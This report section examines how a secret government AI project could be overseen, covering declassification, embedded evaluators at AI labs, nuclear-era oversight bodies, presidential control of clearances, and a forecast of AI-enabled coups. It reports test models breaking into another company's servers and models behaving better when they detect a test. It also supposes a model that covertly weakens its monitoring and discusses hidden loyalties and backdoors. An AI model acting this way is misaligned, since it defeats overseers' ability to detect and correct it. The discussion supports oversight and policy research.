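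The Public Interest Declassification Board advises the president on which historically important records to release and how to improve the declassification system. The president can ignore its advice, so the board can't reduce the backlog of records awaiting review by itself.

Some officials hope that AI will speed up the review of records. Tulsi Gabbard said while she was director of national intelligence that the intelligence agencies needed to use more of it, according to a newsletter from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Software could sort pages faster than people can, but in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Marshall considers decisions at the core of FOIA far riskier to automate than acknowledging letters or removing duplicates. The risk would be greater if an AI project used its own model to decide which of its failures the public could read about.

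The president can bypass the usual procedures and release almost anything at once, although nuclear weapons data has its own statute and the extent of the president's power over it is disputed. In March 2025 Trump announced the release of the remaining files on President Kennedy's assassination, and the National Archives began publishing tens of thousands of pages the next day. The rushed release exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some still alive.

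Presidents can also release information selectively to suit themselves. In 2003 George W. Bush authorized an aide to tell a reporter about parts of a classified intelligence estimate on Iraq, to answer a critic of the war. A president with a secret AI project could publish a model's best results and keep its failures classified, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the omission. But the same power would also let a president publish a safety report in an afternoon.

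### What can late release still achieve?

Twelve weeks passed between Protect Democracy's request and the index of withheld records, which was fast for FOIA but long enough for the government to complete nearly three consecutive 30-day reviews. An order to process records quickly also doesn't settle what an agency must release. In an earlier case cited by the group's lawyers, a judge ordered the Justice Department in February 2006 to hurry with records on the legal basis for the warrantless wiretapping exposed in December 2005. The department released the main legal opinions only between 2011 and 2014, still with deletions.

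Private companies have sometimes been much quicker. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By August 26, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two outside groups it had invited to investigate had published their own analysis, according to Protect Democracy's complaint. OpenAI chose to do this, and another company might not have. But the case shows that engineers can publicly explain a serious failure within about six weeks, while the explanation is still useful to people building the next model.

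Some records stay useful to the public longer than others. After a few months, a list of partners for a particular model may be useful only as evidence of favoritism. A legal opinion on whether the president can seize private laboratories, or the standard officials used to decide when a model was safe enough, could matter for decades. Requesters with limited money would do better to fight for those records than for the test score of a model that nobody uses anymore.

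Records released late can also help people the project has harmed. In the 1990s the Energy Department opened its files on the radiation experiments of the early Cold War. President Clinton apologized in 1995, and the next year the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium, nearly all without their knowledge. Most of the victims had died long before and no official went to prison, but historians and lawmakers could finally see how the experiments had happened.

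None of this can happen if officials destroy the evidence. In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, even though the ACLU was already suing for records on the treatment of detainees. In 2011 a judge declined to hold the agency in contempt. In an AI project, the equivalent would be deleting an old model and its test logs. An investigator in 2051 could then read every memo about whether the model had been safe, but could not run the model to check.

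## Could outside safety researchers test a classified AI system?

Outside researchers don't have to wait for old records if a developer lets them test a model that is still in use. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to let small teams of outsiders work inside their companies and publish their conclusions. Officials running a classified project could copy this arrangement, but secrecy law would change most of its terms.

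### What outsiders can do at private laboratories

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way. OpenAI gave METR a version without guardrails and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post describing the results.

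Tests of a finished model can come too late, according to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. OpenAI was still developing the models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, so no test of a final version could have caught the problem. Other dangers depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use a model. A model may also notice that it is in a test and behave better than usual.

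In September, leaders of the frontier companies promised to let outside evaluators see roughly what an employee sees. Anthropic began doing so with METR in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that METR had six people at Anthropic and that the company could not veto their reports. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Officials in a government project would give much the same reason for secrecy.

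The first results under these terms came in November, from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, announce that the company had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

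METR could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then agreed to changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one so readers could see what the criticism had achieved.

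OpenAI allows less. On November 16, it named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks on site studying how well OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they may see more than the agreed material, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. It will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

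Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out what they will look for, including whether training rewards a model for undermining human control. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

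Evaluators also limit what they publish for reasons outside their contracts. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, METR contested relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but evaluators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to soften their criticism.

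On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later, Reuters reported.

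Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody has settled what an embedded auditor should see, how it should report, or who should pay it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more to lose from bad news about AI than a nonprofit does.

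Government testers have less freedom to publish than these private groups. The White House, for example, stopped CAISI's reports. A company's pledge to admit auditors would not bind a government laboratory.

### What classification would change

The managers of a classified project would first decide which outsiders could enter. A tester would need a clearance, which can take many months and which agencies generally grant only to American citizens. Officials would then have to agree that the tester needed to know about the model. OpenAI similarly approves the people Transluce sends, but Transluce can publicly report any request OpenAI turns down. If a secret project turned a tester away, the tester might be unable to say what the project was.

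Outside testers can now negotiate over redactions, but classification would legally require them to get permission before publishing. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign agreements to submit later writing on related subjects for government review, usually for life. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed any secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from it. METR can publish that Anthropic cut its evidence, but a cleared tester would need an official's approval to reveal even that a cut had been made.

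The penalties are also much harsher. An evaluator who breaks a private nondisclosure agreement risks being sued and losing future work. Someone who leaks classified defense information can get up to ten years in prison for each offense under the Espionage Act, and courts have not let defendants argue that the leak served the public. Even a tester who meant to disclose only a safety problem might stay quiet, because misjudging which details were secret could be a crime.

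Other researchers couldn't repeat tests of a classified AI system. If METR makes a mistake in testing a publicly sold model, another group can run similar tests and point it out. This check is especially important in AI because small changes to a test can change its result, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In a secret project, the same few people could use a bad test for years without anyone finding out.

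Some of the best researchers would be unavailable to test a classified system. Some could not pass a background check, and others would not want a clearance because they would give up the right to publish freely and might later have trouble showing employers what they had done. Researchers who criticized the project would also have reason to worry about losing their clearance. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war and later advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The original charges mentioned that advice, although the commissioners based their final decision on his character and associations. The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after he died.

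Outside testers increase the risk of theft. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key to models that were already public, and in the other, attackers probed its systems (METR). METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a foreign spy agency would try harder if METR held details of a military model. A project could reduce that risk by making testers work on its own premises and computers, as OpenAI does, so the risk is a weak reason to exclude them.

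### The human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how fast the body gets rid of it so they could set exposure limits for workers in the bomb plants. The experiments were safety research that addressed a legitimate worry, but the doctors told almost none of the patients about them.

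In early 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew a declassified report on some of the injections. One official warned that publishing it could bring a "devastating lawsuit". That April Colonel O. G. Haywood, an officer at the commission, wrote the memo telling staff to classify documents about human experiments that might bring lawsuits or bad publicity, without suggesting that an enemy could use them.

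Secrecy also kept good rules from the people who needed them. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson adopted the Nuremberg Code, which requires voluntary consent, for military human experiments involving atomic, biological and chemical weapons. His memo was Top Secret, so many of the researchers who should have followed it could not read it. An AI project could make the same mistake if its rules for stopping a dangerous training run were classified above the level of the engineers running it.

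In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, identified several of the patients by name. Two months later President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, chaired by the bioethicist Ruth Faden. The committee searched several agencies' files and found evidence of nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. In its final report, in October 1995, it concluded that officials had kept some of the experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, as well as for national security.

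The committee also found evidence that complicates the case against secrecy. Most of the experiments used tiny doses that probably hurt nobody, and researchers had published many of them in ordinary journals, including some of the unethical ones. In the 1940s and 1950s, scientists fed radioactive tracers to boys at a Massachusetts institution without properly informing their parents, and colleagues who read the results did not stop them. Publication gives critics a chance to object, but they must first see that something is wrong. The families of the plutonium patients did not get that chance for more than 40 years.

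Another of the committee's cases resembles the position of an embedded evaluator. From about 1950 the Public Health Service studied uranium miners, who were breathing radioactive gas underground. To get the mine owners' permission to enter, its doctors agreed not to alarm the miners. The doctors soon had good reason to think that better ventilation would save lives, and they told government officials so, but several hundred miners died of lung cancer.

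In 1997 President Clinton ordered stronger protections for people in classified experiments. The board that approves such an experiment must include someone from outside the government, and a member who is outvoted can appeal the approval to the head of the agency and then to the president's science adviser.

### How secret programs have let critics in

The nuclear weapons program has long had rival laboratories check each other's work. The Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, after the physicist Edward Teller and others complained that Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The new laboratory also gave the government a second team that could judge Los Alamos's designs. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so each year the heads of the laboratories assess whether the warheads still work and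 are safe. Federal law requires them to use "red teams" to challenge the assessments, and requires the president to send the results to Congress.

A designer from a rival weapons laboratory has clearance, understands the work, and may be eager to find the other laboratory's mistakes. But an expert's warning doesn't ensure that anyone acts. In 1974 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, warned that some older weapons carried on aircraft might detonate in an accident. The Air Force kept one type of missile that worried Sandia's engineers on bombers ready for takeoff until June 1990, by which time the problem had reached Congress and the newspapers.

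Outside scientists with clearances can also review classified work. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the government since 1960, often on classified subjects and mainly over the summer. In 2006 it reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages inside warheads. Earlier estimates suggested the plutonium cores might last only 45 to 60 years, but JASON agreed with the laboratories that, based on newer evidence, most would last at least a century. The government released a summary, and the finding weakened the case for building replacements quickly.

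JASON chooses its own members, which protects its independence, but the agencies that hire it choose the questions it studies. In 2002 it refused to admit scientists picked by the Pentagon's research agency, which then stopped funding it. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract with JASON, and the Energy Department's weapons agency stepped in to fund it. JASON survived both times because it had more than one possible customer, which a panel advising a single AI project would lack.

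The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has stronger legal backing. Congress created it in 1988, after years of revelations about accidents and contamination at the secret plants that made nuclear weapons. Its five members must be experts in nuclear safety. The board chooses what to examine, and it can inspect the Energy Department's weapons sites, station staff there and demand documents. It publishes its recommendations, except for any classified parts. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one, but the board cannot order a facility to close.

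In 2009 the board warned that an earthquake and fire at Los Alamos's plutonium building could expose people nearby to far more radiation than the Energy Department's guideline allowed. The department accepted the recommendation and strengthened the building. The public could read the warning about this highly secret building without anyone revealing how a warhead works.

But the board's position has weakened. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to the department's sites and staff, and Congress had to change the law to protect that access. By 2025 only two of the board's five seats were filled, one short of a quorum. Its staff could keep inspecting, but a president who disliked the board's advice could leave it without a quorum by not nominating new members.

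Congress also excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's functions. If lawmakers copied that rule for AI, experts could inspect the data center's security and the staff's procedures but could not examine the model.

### Which of these could catch a misaligned model?

Suppose a secret project trains a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its makers don't intend. It passes its safety tests, but when staff use it to write code, it occasionally weakens the software that monitors it. To catch this, a tester would probably need earlier versions of the model from training, records of its everyday use, and freedom to invent tests the project's staff had not thought of.

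A few capable outsiders can find a lot when they have access to a developer's internal systems. In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, someone from METR and someone from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks, with similar results. Both companies employ many skilled safety researchers, who had evidently missed these weaknesses. So a classified project might catch serious problems with only a handful of cleared testers, if they were very skilled and could examine whatever they chose.

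| Arrangement | Chance of finding a misaligned model | Who decides what to examine | What officials could do to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Good, if they see training and internal use | Evaluators, within limits the developer sets | Deny access or classify the findings |
| Rival laboratory | Good, because it has equal skill and its own models to compare | The rival's scientists | Merge the laboratories |
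| Panel like JASON | Fair, but only if officials ask about the right thing | The agency paying for the study | End the contract |
| Safety board created by law | Fair for bad procedures; poor for the model itself if Congress excludes it | The board | Leave its seats empty |
| Defense research center | Fair on standard tests | The sponsoring agency | Ask for narrower tests |

The last row comes from a proposal for the existing review of private models. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the review's standard and applies it. Liu proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. That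 independence would help when the government is judging a company's model, but in a government project the Pentagon might be both the developer and the center's main customer.

Embedded evaluators would rely most on the project's good will, because nearly everything they can do now depends on a contract the developer chose to sign. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. A private company that expelled METR would face awkward questions from the press, its customers and its staff, but a secret project could remove its testers without anyone outside noticing.

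A safety board would depend least on the project's day-to-day cooperation, since officials would break the law by refusing it documents. But it would be worse at finding problems unless Congress let it run the model and hire people who know how to test it. The technical board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would have the expertise, but it would still need testers who don't work for the team that built the model.

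Scientists at rival laboratories have an advantage over visiting experts because they do the same work every day. But two such laboratories might share a blind spot, especially if they used similar training methods, and both would want the program to continue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already form an unplanned system of rivals, with separate staff, separate models and a commercial reason to look for faults in each other's products. If a president merged them into one project, the government would immediately lose that competition and would have to set up a second team to get any of it back.

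## Could a president use secrecy to take personal control of the project?

Merging the private laboratories would also give one person power over most of the people overseeing the project. A president decides who may see classified information and can fire many of the officials who investigate the executive branch. The danger is executive capture, in which a president or a small circle controls a public program for their own ends, without checks from the other branches. The powers that would allow this already exist, and President Trump has used several of them since January 2025. The claim that advanced AI would make capture much easier is a forecast.

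### Who controls the secrets?

Presidents write most of the classification rules, so the legal question is whether anyone else can limit them. The Supreme Court's strongest statement on the subject is in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*. In 1983 the Navy denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a Trident nuclear submarine base, because of old criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, then fired him because his job required one. The justices ruled 5–3 that an appeals board could not review the denial. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that a president's authority over access to secrets comes mainly from the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief, and doesn't depend on any statute. But he also wrote that courts are reluctant to intervene "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". The Court was interpreting an existing statute and did not decide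 whether Congress could pass a different one that allowed review.

Executive branch lawyers have cited *Egan* to argue that Congress can do little to restrict a president's control of secrets. In the 1990s, President Clinton's Justice Department argued that Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to share classified information with legislators without permission. Congress passed a whistleblower law in 1998 anyway, and Clinton signed it but reserved his authority over what legislators would receive.

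Past practice favors the view that Congress can regulate government secrecy. Congress has regulated nuclear secrets since 1946 and requires presidents to report covert actions, and presidents have mostly complied. Since the steel seizure case, judges have considered a president's power weakest when Congress has forbidden the action. But the Supreme Court has never settled how far Congress may go, and a president can act on a broad view of presidential power even if no court has accepted that view, as Bush did with Stellar Wind, a warrantless surveillance program.

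### Choosing who is told

A president could personally decide who knew about an AI project, as Bush did with Stellar Wind. A president can also speed up access. On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered staff to give Top Secret clearances, for up to six months, to White House appointees whose background checks were unfinished. A president could use the same method to put a trusted aide inside an AI laboratory within days, while the laboratory's safety testers waited months for clearance.

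Revoking a clearance would end most careers in a classified project. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of people including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Letitia James, the New York attorney general, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Biden had already said in 2021 that Trump should not receive the intelligence briefings that former presidents customarily get.

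The 2025 list also named Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents whistleblowers. He sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali blocked the order as it applied to him (AP's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* (2025)). Ali considered the order political retribution, but he left the government free to revoke Zaid's clearance through its usual procedures, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

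Trump also suspended clearances at several large law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who investigated him. Four sued, and four lower courts struck down the orders. When the government appealed, its lawyer told the judges in May 2026 that courts cannot review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even if the reason is the holder's race or religion, or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*). He relied on an earlier appeals ruling, *Lee v. Garland*. Paul Clement, who represented the firms, answered that *Lee* concerned individuals, not a firm's entire staff. According to The Texas Lawbook, he pointed out that a lawyer at one of the firms had received a clearance on February 12, 2025, less than a month before Trump's order against it.

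Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026) suggests that the judges were doubtful about the orders. The same court had also scheduled Zaid's case for that day, and neither appeal seems to have produced a ruling by early December. If the government wins on its broadest argument, a president could openly use clearances to punish critics. If it loses, a more careful president would still have many ways to do so less openly. Trump named his targets in public orders, which gave judges evidence of his motive. An official who wanted to remove a troublesome safety engineer could instead revoke that one clearance through the usual process and cite a relative abroad as the reason.

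### Removing the watchdogs

On January 24, 2025, Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. One was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who would have been responsible for investigating a military AI project. Presidents may fire inspectors general, but the law requires them to give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons, and Trump gave none.

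Eight of the fired officials sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them (Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025)). She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm, since Trump could have given notice and fired them when the notice period ended. The case was still open in August 2026. A later president could conclude that skipping the notice has few consequences.

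An administration can also restrict an inspector general without firing them. The law lets the defense secretary stop an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans if the secretary considers this necessary for national security. The secretary must tell Congress, which at least gives legislators a reason to ask questions.

Also in January 2025, Trump fired the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had doubted the value of the NSA's phone records program. That left the five-seat board with one member, too few to take official action. The board reviews counterterrorism programs, so it would cover an AI project only where officials used the models against terrorism. Its members serve six-year terms, but the law does not expressly stop a president from firing them, as Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence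 and privacy oversight body* (2025) noted.

Two of the three fired members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, because unrestricted power to fire members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order that summer (D.C. Circuit, 2025), then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

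On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protection (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The privacy board case was apparently still undecided on November 13, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the fired members.

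LeBlanc and Felten can still argue that their board only investigates and advises. The appeals court upheld the firing of two other officials in December 2025 because their agencies wielded significant executive power (Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory, OK'ing firing of two independent agency* (2025)). A board that could block an AI training run, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so a president could probably fire its members at will. An advisory board might keep its independence, but it couldn't block a run.

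### Reporting a problem lawfully

An engineer who saw a president misusing the project could lawfully report it, but only to certain people. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency takes an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The inspector general then sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee may go directly to the committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

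The law defines an urgent concern as a serious abuse or violation of law in a classified intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, or retaliation against someone who reported a problem. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count. If the engineer saw the model searching a senator's email, the complaint would clearly qualify. A complaint that a training run was reckless might not, because the run probably wouldn't break any law.

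The best-known test of this process came in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Biden, then a political rival. The complaint also alleged that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system reserved for especially sensitive secrets. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. But Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised him that it did not concern an intelligence activity.

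Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, but not what it contained. After two weeks of public pressure, the administration handed it over. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. The next April, Trump fired Atkinson, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. Congress has since made the inspector general the sole judge of whether a concern is urgent, so a director can no longer withhold a complaint by disputing its urgency, as Maguire did. But the president still chooses the inspector general, with the Senate's consent, and can fire one who forwards an unwelcome complaint.

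A whistleblower also needs a lawyer who can see classified information. Zaid, who helped represent the 2019 complainant, is one of the few lawyers who regularly do this work, and the order revoking his clearance threatened his ability to continue.

Officials may not lawfully punish an employee for using the proper channels, but the people who enforce that rule have also become easier to remove. Most civil servants outside the intelligence agencies can take a complaint of retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which heard Egan's case. In March 2025 an appeals court let Trump remove the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger (Roll Call's *Appeals court allows Trump removal of Hampton Dellinger* (2025)). That December the court upheld the dismissals of two officials, one of them a member of the board, and the Supreme Court declined to hear her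 case the day after *Slaughter* (Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*).

Intelligence employees mostly have to appeal within the executive branch, but judges can sometimes make agencies allow those appeals. In July 2026 an appeals court required the CIA and the director of national intelligence to allow appeals by officers they had fired over their diversity work (Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*), but it did not reinstate the officers.

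### The forecast: a coup with AI

None of these events involved an AI project. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what might happen if a leader with such powers also controlled very advanced AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI. They argue that such AI could let a small group or even one person seize a country, including an established democracy. Their argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, which they acknowledge did not exist when they wrote.

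A president who tried to seize power would most likely do so through an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on the office one at a time until nobody can stop the next step. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but had become authoritarian by 2020. Leaders have carried out executive coups without AI, but they needed the cooperation of many officials, soldiers and judges.

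The argument starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom might refuse an order or stall. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader could replace the people doing them with systems trained to obey one person. The authors expect public pressure to make such systems follow the law, but they think a crisis could overwhelm that pressure. In one of their scenarios, a military facing a rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

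If officials classified the models' behavior document, legislators might not learn whose orders came first until a president gave an illegal one.

Another worry is that a developer might give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to serve one person while it appeared to serve the government. Staff would use that model to help build later ones, and it could pass the loyalty on to them, including systems that ran weapons or advised officials. Auditors would probably need access to the training data, the code and the model's internals to find it.

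Few outsiders would see what happens inside a classified project, but strict compartments within it could help. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcast host Daniel Filan that separating teams makes it harder to install hidden loyalties in a model, because the people training it can't teach it to pass tests they have never seen. This protection would disappear if one official had access to every compartment.

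The third risk is exclusive access. Leaders could keep the strongest systems for themselves and plausibly justify it on national security grounds. A president whose advisers had far better AI than the opposition could use it to find weaknesses in the law, plan campaigns and choose which opponents to prosecute. In another scenario, a president uses secret hacking tools to take over the military's robots when the legislature resists. Classification would keep others from getting the same tools, and might keep them from knowing the tools existed.

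The three risks reinforce each other. AI researchers loyal to the president could install hidden loyalties in other AI systems without any human engineer noticing, and an AI adviser available only to the president could plan how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Losing the people who might refuse

Davidson's group relies heavily on the idea that human staff restrain leaders, and history supports it well. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that some military commanders refused orders from South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, when he declared martial law in December 2024. Legislators got into the parliament building and voted the decree down within hours. In the United States, the 2004 confrontation at Ashcroft's hospital bed forced changes to Stellar Wind because senior officials were ready to resign. An AI system could not exert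 the same pressure, because it has no career to give up and its resignation would not embarrass anyone.

Staff also reveal what their superiors hide. In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars list scandals that became public because insiders spoke up, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, where a soldier gave investigators the photographs. They expect developers to build government AI to protect secrets rather than report wrongdoing, and suspect that officials might therefore give it their most controversial work. Someone planning an abuse would have a strong reason to automate that work first.

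AI systems could also provide better evidence of abuse than human staff, since developers can log everything a model does and use other models to search the logs for suspicious requests. The Lawfare scholars ask whether a government AI system could report abuses to Congress automatically. It probably could, but the people who built it would work under the leader it might report.

| Risk | What has happened by late 2026 | What remains a forecast |
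|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | The military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in a raid in Venezuela and for targeting in Iran | AI replaces most soldiers or officials and puts a leader's orders above the law |
| Hidden loyalties | Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until a trigger appears | A leading model conceals its loyalty from skilled auditors with full access |
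| Exclusive access | Executive Order 14409 lets the government see some models up to 30 days before other partners | One official controls systems far stronger than anyone else's |

### Replies to the argument

Thousands of people could work on the project without anyone exposing a plot, because staff can know about a project without knowing what its leaders intend. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and most did not know they were helping to build a bomb. Automation would also reduce the number of people who knew anything. The plot would not need the whole army, either. Davidson argues that a minority can win if everyone else believes it has already won, so he thinks it might be enough for 10 percent of military systems to be secretly loyal while the rest did nothing.

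A better reply is that a president might not need secrecy to take control. Davidson himself told Filan that a president could do everything openly, claiming a legitimate reason at each step. Trump's firings were public, and judges found several unlawful, yet most of the officials didn't get their jobs back. Where a leader can act openly, classification adds less to the danger than the forecast might suggest. It matters more for hidden loyalties and exclusive access, which opponents can't fight unless they know about them.

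Supporters of a government project argue that private laboratories can be just as secretive and answer to fewer people. Davidson agrees that company leaders have exclusive access to their AI by default, while a president would have to take it from them. The public also doesn't elect a company's chief executive or board and can't vote them out. But a company has no army and no power to classify evidence. Its leaders would have to hide any loyalty to themselves that they built into the AI, and a tester might find it years later in a stored copy. A government project would give the president control of the laboratory and the army, along with the power to keep both secret.

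One project may also be easier to oversee than several. Overseers would have one set of logs to read, and one developer could spend more on safety because it had no domestic rivals to beat. Davidson and his coauthors accept that centralizing the work could slow the race and make it harder for foreign spies to steal models. They still advise against it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a single project would have no equally skilled competitor to examine its models. An inspector with full access to one project would probably do better than several inspectors with partial access to many, but only if the project's leader couldn't fire that inspector.

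Filan objected that someone who built a model that deceived everyone else should worry that it was deceiving them too. Davidson thought a developer might have good tests of its own and feel safe, but he agreed that this fear could discourage a plotter from spreading the model quickly. He also pointed out that separate systems, rather than one general model, would directly run drones and other weapons. Military contractors already looking for foreign sabotage might find the hidden controls in those systems.

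The last objection to the forecast is that today's AI can't do what it requires. In April 2025 the authors thought that the deception researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. Models have improved greatly since then, so that judgment may be out of date. But armies still depend on human soldiers, and there is no public evidence that any frontier model has a hidden loyalty to a political leader. The forecast's logic is plausible, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is to come true.

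A president could also abuse a secret project without staging a coup. The Lawfare scholars argue that existing AI systems can already support wider surveillance and more persuasive propaganda. If no inspector general was willing to examine the classified program, a president could use those tools to search opponents' records for something to prosecute while soldiers and civil servants went on doing their jobs.

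## How do the United Kingdom and other democracies oversee secret programs?

An American president can fire many of the people who investigate secret programs. Other democracies choose and protect their overseers differently, and a few let judges block an intelligence operation before it starts. Britain is the closest comparison, because it also built nuclear weapons in secret and now has a government institute that tests frontier AI. Parliament is less able to check the government than Congress is, because the prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons.

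### The committee that reads the secrets

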